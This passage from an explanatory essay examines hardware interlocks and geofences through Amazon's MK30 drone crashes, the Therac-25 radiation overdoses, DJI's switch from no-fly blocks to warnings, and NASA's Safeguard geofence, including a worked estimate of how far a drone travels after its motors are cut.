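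Bloomberg could not establish why Amazon removed the switches. Engineers often remove parts that seem redundant to save cost and weight. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that the reason was a change in how the drone delivers packages. Amazon designed the MK27 to land in customers' gardens and enclosed its propellers to protect people and pets. The MK30 drops packages from about 13 ft and normally lands only at its base. Switches that confirm a landing may have looked unnecessary on Amazon's own pads. But they also kept a false altitude reading from stopping the motors in flight, and the MK30 still needed that protection.

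Amazon paused its drone flights after the crashes, though it said they were not the main reason. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that the company attributed the pause to dust, which could occasionally interfere with the MK30's altitude sensor. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March 2025. Kudrna said that the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but she declined to explain how. Amazon has thus restored the principle of a vote among sensors without restoring the switches. The protection this gives depends on whether dust or fog can distort all the new inputs at once.

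Later MK30 accidents were collisions that squat switches would not have prevented. In October 2025, two of the drones hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other. Other MK30s caught cables while climbing away from customers' homes, in Texas in November 2025 and in Michigan a year later.

### The Therac-25: one bug, two machines

The Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, provides better evidence of what hardware protection can prevent. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that the previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not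 to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

Two of the overdoses happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The software error behind them worked like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and moved on to the end of the form.
2. The software took its beam settings from the entry and began adjusting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
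3. Within those eight seconds, she moved the cursor back, corrected the entry and returned to the end of the form.
4. The software looked for corrections only while it set the first magnet, so it missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
5. A separate part of the software did read the correction, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

The turntable carries the equipment that shapes the beam for each kind of treatment. Its position no longer matched the beam settings, and the software had no check that compared the two.

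The first Tyler patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, concentrated on about a centimetre of his back. The machine displayed only "Malfunction 54" and an apparent underdose of 6 units instead of 202, and the operator, who was used to minor faults, pressed the key to continue. Leveson and Turner explain that such an intense beam saturated the dose sensors, which gave a low reading. Like the MK30's lidar, the sensors failed in the situation they had to detect.

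The Therac-20 had the same bug as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. He found that certain ways of editing the treatment data caused this, and traced the problem to the bug. The machine's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

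The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared a software error, but only the Therac-25, which lacked the independent circuits, injured people. Accident records rarely allow such a direct comparison. The circuits also hid the error. Fuses had been blowing on the university's Therac-20 ever since it acquired the machine, but nobody connected them with the software until the Texas accidents. The Therac-20's clean record therefore did not show that its software would be safe without the circuits.

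In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL did not consider software errors, arguing that extensive testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It assigned the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without explaining the figure.

After the Tyler accidents, AECL first told hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor back. It then prepared a longer list of corrections, but in January 1987, before it had installed them, a different software error gave a patient in Yakima, Washington, a fatal overdose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not reliably keep the machine safe, and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit, independent of the software, that shuts off the beam after a single pulse that is too strong. The earlier protection needed three high readings in a row, which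 took 300 milliseconds.

The new interlock was also a check. It measured the turntable's position with a potentiometer, an electrical sensor. The FDA questioned how reliable that design was. The interlock's advantage was that an error in the treatment software could not disable it.

Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Hardware generally fails in fewer ways than software, so its failures are easier to protect against. But they warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on any single cause, and they criticise AECL's poor software engineering and its slow investigation of early reports. They write that coding errors like the Therac-25's are unusual, and that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as failing to plan for some condition in the environment. Failing to plan for rain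 or dust that can confuse a lidar would be one such mistake.

Leveson returned to the subject three decades later in *The Therac-25* and observed that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. A physical part therefore does not guarantee independence from software. For example, a squat switch protects a drone from a bad lidar reading, but not from an error in the program that counts the votes.

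### DJI turns a block into a warning

In 2013, DJI introduced a geofencing system, GEO, that restricted the drone's operator rather than its software. The drone compared its satellite position with a stored map of restricted zones, such as the areas around airports and prisons. Its motors would not start inside a zone. If it approached from outside, it stopped at the boundary, whatever the operator did with the control sticks. This was a checked constraint, and it depended on satellite reception, an up-to-date map and software that the owner had not modified.

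The block also stopped lawful flights. An operator with the FAA's permission to fly near an airport still had to ask DJI to unlock the zone, which could delay police officers, firefighters or a company inspecting the airport's buildings. DJI had drawn its map separately from the FAA's, so the block could also cover places where flying was legal. These were false interventions if a flight that the authorities permit counts as safe.

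On 13 January 2025, DJI (2025) replaced its American map with the FAA's data and turned the former no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app now alerts an operator who flies near controlled airspace, but the operator can dismiss the alert and keep flying. The operator still needs the FAA's authorisation by law. The new map reaches a drone only after its operator connects the app to the internet and accepts the update.

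DJI says it created GEO voluntarily when consumer drones were new and formal rules were sparse. Aviation authorities have since drawn up their own maps and rules. They also require Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight and makes the rules easier to enforce. DJI says the change fits the principle that the operator bears final responsibility.

Boeing makes a similar argument for letting pilots exceed an airliner's flight limits, but airline pilots have years of training, and the owner of a new drone may have almost none. Remote ID helps the police find an operator whose drone has entered a restricted area, and the threat of a fine may deter others, but Remote ID doesn't stop the drone. Warnings are also the last measure robot designers rely on.

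### The Los Angeles collision

On 9 January 2025, four days before the change, a small DJI drone hit an aircraft that was fighting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The collision made a hole in the wing and put the aircraft out of service for several days. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, was among the critics of the company's decision. He argued that it could have the greatest effect on pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. A warning is enough for careful operators, but a block also stops those who don't read or understand the warning.

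The collision happened before the change, so the change could not have caused it. It is also weak evidence for keeping the block, since GEO was still in force in the United States and did not prevent the flight. The operator's lawyers said that he had relied on the drone's geofencing and that it had failed. Restrictions around a wildfire can appear and move within hours, so a geofence can enforce them only if the drone's map is updated as quickly.

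No published measurement shows whether violations have risen or fallen because of DJI's change. *Analyzing Trends in UAS Altitude Deviations in the United States* (Kashyap, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) covers reports to the FAA of drones flying above 400 ft, but its data run from January 2021 to December 2024 and end just before the change. More recent reports would be hard to interpret, because a pilot who glimpses a drone can seldom tell who made it, and the number of drone flights changes from year to year.

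Europe may offer a better comparison. DJI made the same change in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany, in January 2024. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. Researchers could compare violations per flight in countries where DJI had made the change with those where it had not yet done so. The comparison would be imperfect, because DJI began with countries whose official maps met existing technical standards, and those countries may also enforce their rules differently.

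The FAA has proposed a rule, Part 108, to expand commercial drone flights beyond the operator's sight. FLYING reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association cited the two Amazon crane collisions as a reason to slow down. In November 2026, Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reported that delivery companies were expanding ahead of the rule.

### NASA's Safeguard

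NASA's Langley Research Center developed Safeguard, a geofence for small drones that is more independent than DJI's. It is a separate unit that finds its own position, so it does not rely on the drone's autopilot. Its developers used formal methods to verify the calculations that compare the drone's position with the boundary. When the drone gets close to the boundary, the unit issues a warning so the autopilot or operator can turn the drone back. If the drone continues, the unit cuts power to the motors. A faulty update to the flight software, like the one on the MK30, would not disable this protection.

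A drone without power keeps moving forward as it falls, so the unit has to act well before the boundary. If the drone flies level at speed v and height H, and the unit takes a time τ to respond, the drone lands at a distance of roughly

v(τ + √(2H/g))

This ignores wind and air resistance. The table uses a speed of 15 m/s and a response time of 0.5 seconds.

| Height | Duration of the fall | Distance needed before the boundary |
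|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.0 s | 38 m |
| 50 m | 3.2 s | 55 m |
| 120 m | 4.9 s | 82 m |

Every point in a field 150 m wide is within 75 m of an edge, so a drone at an altitude of 120 m could not cross the field at this speed without triggering a shutdown, even if its operator intended to turn in time. It would have to fly lower or more slowly.

Cutting the motors keeps the drone inside the boundary, but it does not protect people underneath. It also destroyed the two MK30s. If Safeguard miscalculated the drone's position, it could bring down a drone far from the boundary, whereas a false alert in DJI's app would only briefly distract the operator. A geofence that can cut the motors therefore needs much stronger verification than one that only displays a warning.

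However, verification cannot show that the boundary is right, because Safeguard enforces whatever area its users load before the flight. If a fire crew has permission to enter a closed area but nobody has updated the boundary, the unit will still stop their drone.
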